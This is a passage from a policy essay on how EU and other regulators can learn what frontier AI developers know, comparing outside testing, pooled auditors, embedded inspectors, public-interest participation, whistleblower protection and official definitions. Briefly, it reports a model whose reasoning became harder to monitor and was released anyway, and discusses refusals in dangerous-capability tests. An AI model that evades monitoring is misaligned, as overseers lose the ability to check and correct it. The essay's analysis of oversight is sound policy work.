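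Many of the people who could do this work come from the companies and may go back. von Knebel reports mixed evidence on such moves. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire officials who were tougher than average, which would reward competence. Others find that commissioners who later join industry become friendlier to it in their last year in office. Long bans on moving to industry would reduce the temptation to favor a future employer but make recruitment even harder.

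Governments can also hire private evaluators. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces that FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, will lead work for the EU on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For evaluations under Article 92, the Commission must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any AI provider over at least the past 12 months, but it need not reject the expert because of them. This is sensible, since the few organisations with experience of unreleased models got it through agreements with the developers.

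An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who pays an auditor can affect what the auditor reports. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some plants auditors who were paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some of their readings independently rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment tested these changes together, it does not isolate the effect of payment.

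A regulator could run such a pool for frontier AI, but rechecking the results would be harder. Inspectors in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again with the same instrument, while two teams testing the same model may disagree because they used different prompts.

Ball proposes letting companies choose among private certifiers that the government authorises and oversees. Companies that volunteered would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause with their models. Coglianese and colleagues describe similar rewards for disclosure. American workplace safety officials, for example, spare firms routine inspections if they open up their records and pass a rigorous review. But competing certifiers have a reason to be lenient with the companies that choose them. Ball includes safeguards against such leniency, but victims of misuse would still lose a possible claim against the developer.

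Every outside tester is also a security risk, because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect any model it received, its spokesman gave no specifics, according to The Decoder. The July regulation requires experts to maintain security protocols but does not specify how strong these must be. Testing on the developer's machines would keep the weights in one place.

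The regulation also lets the Commission require a company to turn off logging of testers' activity. This stops the company from learning the test questions and training its next model on them. But the same logs help a company detect theft, so officials will have to decide which risk concerns them more.

### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Hungary proposed a more ambitious arrangement in an informal paper in October 2026. A Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts would join companies' work during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop a model if necessary. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, described the team to the news agency MTI in remarks carried by 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). The paper also asks for evaluators whom governments have vetted and security-cleared in advance, and for national contact points in case a company loses control of a model.

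An inspector on site could see a problem before anyone had written a question about it. At Boeing, FAA staff knew about parts of the flight-control software, but few understood all of it. An inspector who sat in on the design meetings might have noticed how much more powerful the system had become.

Being on site every day also makes it harder for inspectors to stay independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants but moves them on after at most seven years. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned the finance professor David Beim to report on its bank supervision. He found its staff too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Inspectors with the power to stop a model might also find it awkward to criticise a decision they had earlier let pass.

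Hungary's team would need a legal basis, because the Commission does not apply the AI Act during testing. Most frontier developers work in the United States, whose government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models this year. The EU could make inspection a condition of selling in Europe, but a company could respond by releasing its models there later or not at all.

Dario Amodei has voluntarily committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators. Tanács welcomed the idea but said that companies' own promises are not enough. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that ministers meeting in Brussels on 1 December called for an international agreement on AI safety, but mentions no decision on Hungary's team.

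### Someone else at the table

All these arrangements give officials more information, but none stops them from growing close to the companies. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy called tripartism in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A public interest group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat at negotiations between the regulator and the company, and the same right to sue as the regulator. An official who wanted to favour a company would then have to do so in front of a group with a reason to object.

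The group might itself be captured, or be so zealous that it blocks sensible compromises. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want a rival group to be able to take over its role. For frontier AI, the harder question is whether a charity should see details of a dangerous model.

EU procedure already has a way to show secrets to outsiders. When the Commission moves to fine a company, the July regulation lets lawyers and technical experts hired by the company read the Commission's file, unredacted except in exceptional cases, if they promise not to share its contents with anyone, even the company. The Commission could offer similar terms to a few experts chosen by public interest groups, which would give critics in a consultation the evidence they now lack. These experts could not tell the groups' members what they had read, but they could tell officials that a company's claim was wrong.

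Tripartism could also start with less sensitive meetings. In the Signatory Taskforce, the AI Office tells companies how it interprets the Code of Practice. Civil society has no seat there, although the topics in July included how companies inform copyright holders about their web crawlers.

Carpenter and Moss collect several further remedies in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that aim to repair regulation without abandoning it. One is to pay for consumer advocates. In Texas a public office represents policyholders before the insurance regulator, and the national association of state insurance regulators funds consumer representatives to attend its meetings. Agencies can also seek experts with varied backgrounds and appoint an internal devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. The White House could review agencies' failures to act as well as their rules. This would suit frontier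 AI, where a company's greatest success may be preventing a rule from being proposed.

Funding outside groups helps most when they have too much material to review. If a charity's single analyst needs 40 working days to check a 2,000-page submission, three analysts could do it in about 13. Canada's energy regulator pays individuals and non-profit groups outside the industry to prepare evidence and take part in hearings. Officials have to screen out groups that an industry secretly funds, and a group that depends on a regulator's grants may criticize the regulator less. Outside groups also can't use the funding to buy access to an unreleased model.

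Regulators can also make their own reasoning easier to check. Peru's communications and energy regulators publish a table with each final decision, listing who commented, what they said, and why the regulator accepted or rejected each comment. A table like this for the EU's Code of Practice would have made the chairs explain why they dropped the checks on third-party datasets. The table would not show what companies said in private unless officials had to enter that too.

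### Employees who know

When a fact concerns one company, its staff may be the only people who can contradict the company's account. In 2003 a whistleblower's report to New York's attorney general about illegal trading in mutual funds led to a federal investigation and new rules. The AI Office now has a confidential whistleblower tool and can interview company staff during investigations.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

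The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality policy while doing useful safety work, and a company can apply a policy more strictly to people who embarrass it. To judge, outsiders would need to see the messages, the policy, and how OpenAI treated similar breaches. Whatever the reason, other employees now know they can lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with an evaluator, so METR may learn less from its next interviews.

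California's law, SB 53, might not have protected the three. It protects employees who work on catastrophic risk when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but its list does not include private evaluators. California could add approved evaluators to the list. It could also ban settlements that stop employees from talking to the regulator, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did in 1990. Companies would reasonably want limits, because an employee could leak model weights or personal data and call it a safety report. A secure official channel would address part of that concern.

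### Definitions that the companies still write

A regulator with documents, access and informants can still end up judging a company on the company's own terms. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) points out that the Code of Practice specifies when developers must disclose something but largely lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it.

One of her examples comes from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refuses a dangerous task in a test, which could mean that it is unwilling or unable. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which is the cautious choice because it makes the model look more capable of harm. Another developer could count them as failures. If a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, refuses 40 and fails 30, it scores 70% by OpenAI's method and 30% by the other. An official who compared the two companies' scores would mainly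 be seeing a difference in how they count refusals.

Some of these choices go beyond method. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company released the model anyway because it was relying mainly on alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. Better tests would not settle how much loss of monitoring is acceptable.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life, from identifying risks to monitoring after release, where a developer must make a judgement that science cannot settle. Each company would say what it decided at each point and why. The Office could compare the answers and challenge the outliers, but it would not prescribe what companies decide.

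This would take fairly little work, and the examples show that officials could draft a first list from public documents. But companies could fill it with standard phrases, and a shared list would not stop them from all making the same lenient choice. For facts that feed directly into a legal duty, such as training compute or the number of incidents, officials would do better to write the definition themselves after hearing the companies' objections.

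No single arrangement covers all six kinds of private knowledge that matter most for rules on frontier AI:

| What the developer knows | Arrangement that suits it best | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| What unreleased models can do | Testing by a public body with a legal right to the newest version | The EU does not apply its rules during testing, and testers need strong security |
| How the company uses models in-house | Regular compulsory reports, with spot checks of the records behind them | The American state laws give officials no right to test models |
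| What has gone wrong | Fast incident reports under an official definition, plus protected channels for staff | Companies may not notice what their agents do |
| How well safeguards work | Attacks by outside testers whom a regulator assigns and a common pool pays | Two teams may get different results |
| How much compute went into training | A figure for each model from company records, counted by an official method | Methods change, and officials must keep the definition current |
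| What a rule would cost | Open consultation, comparing several companies' answers with what they tell investors | Nobody knows the cost of a rule that does not exist yet |
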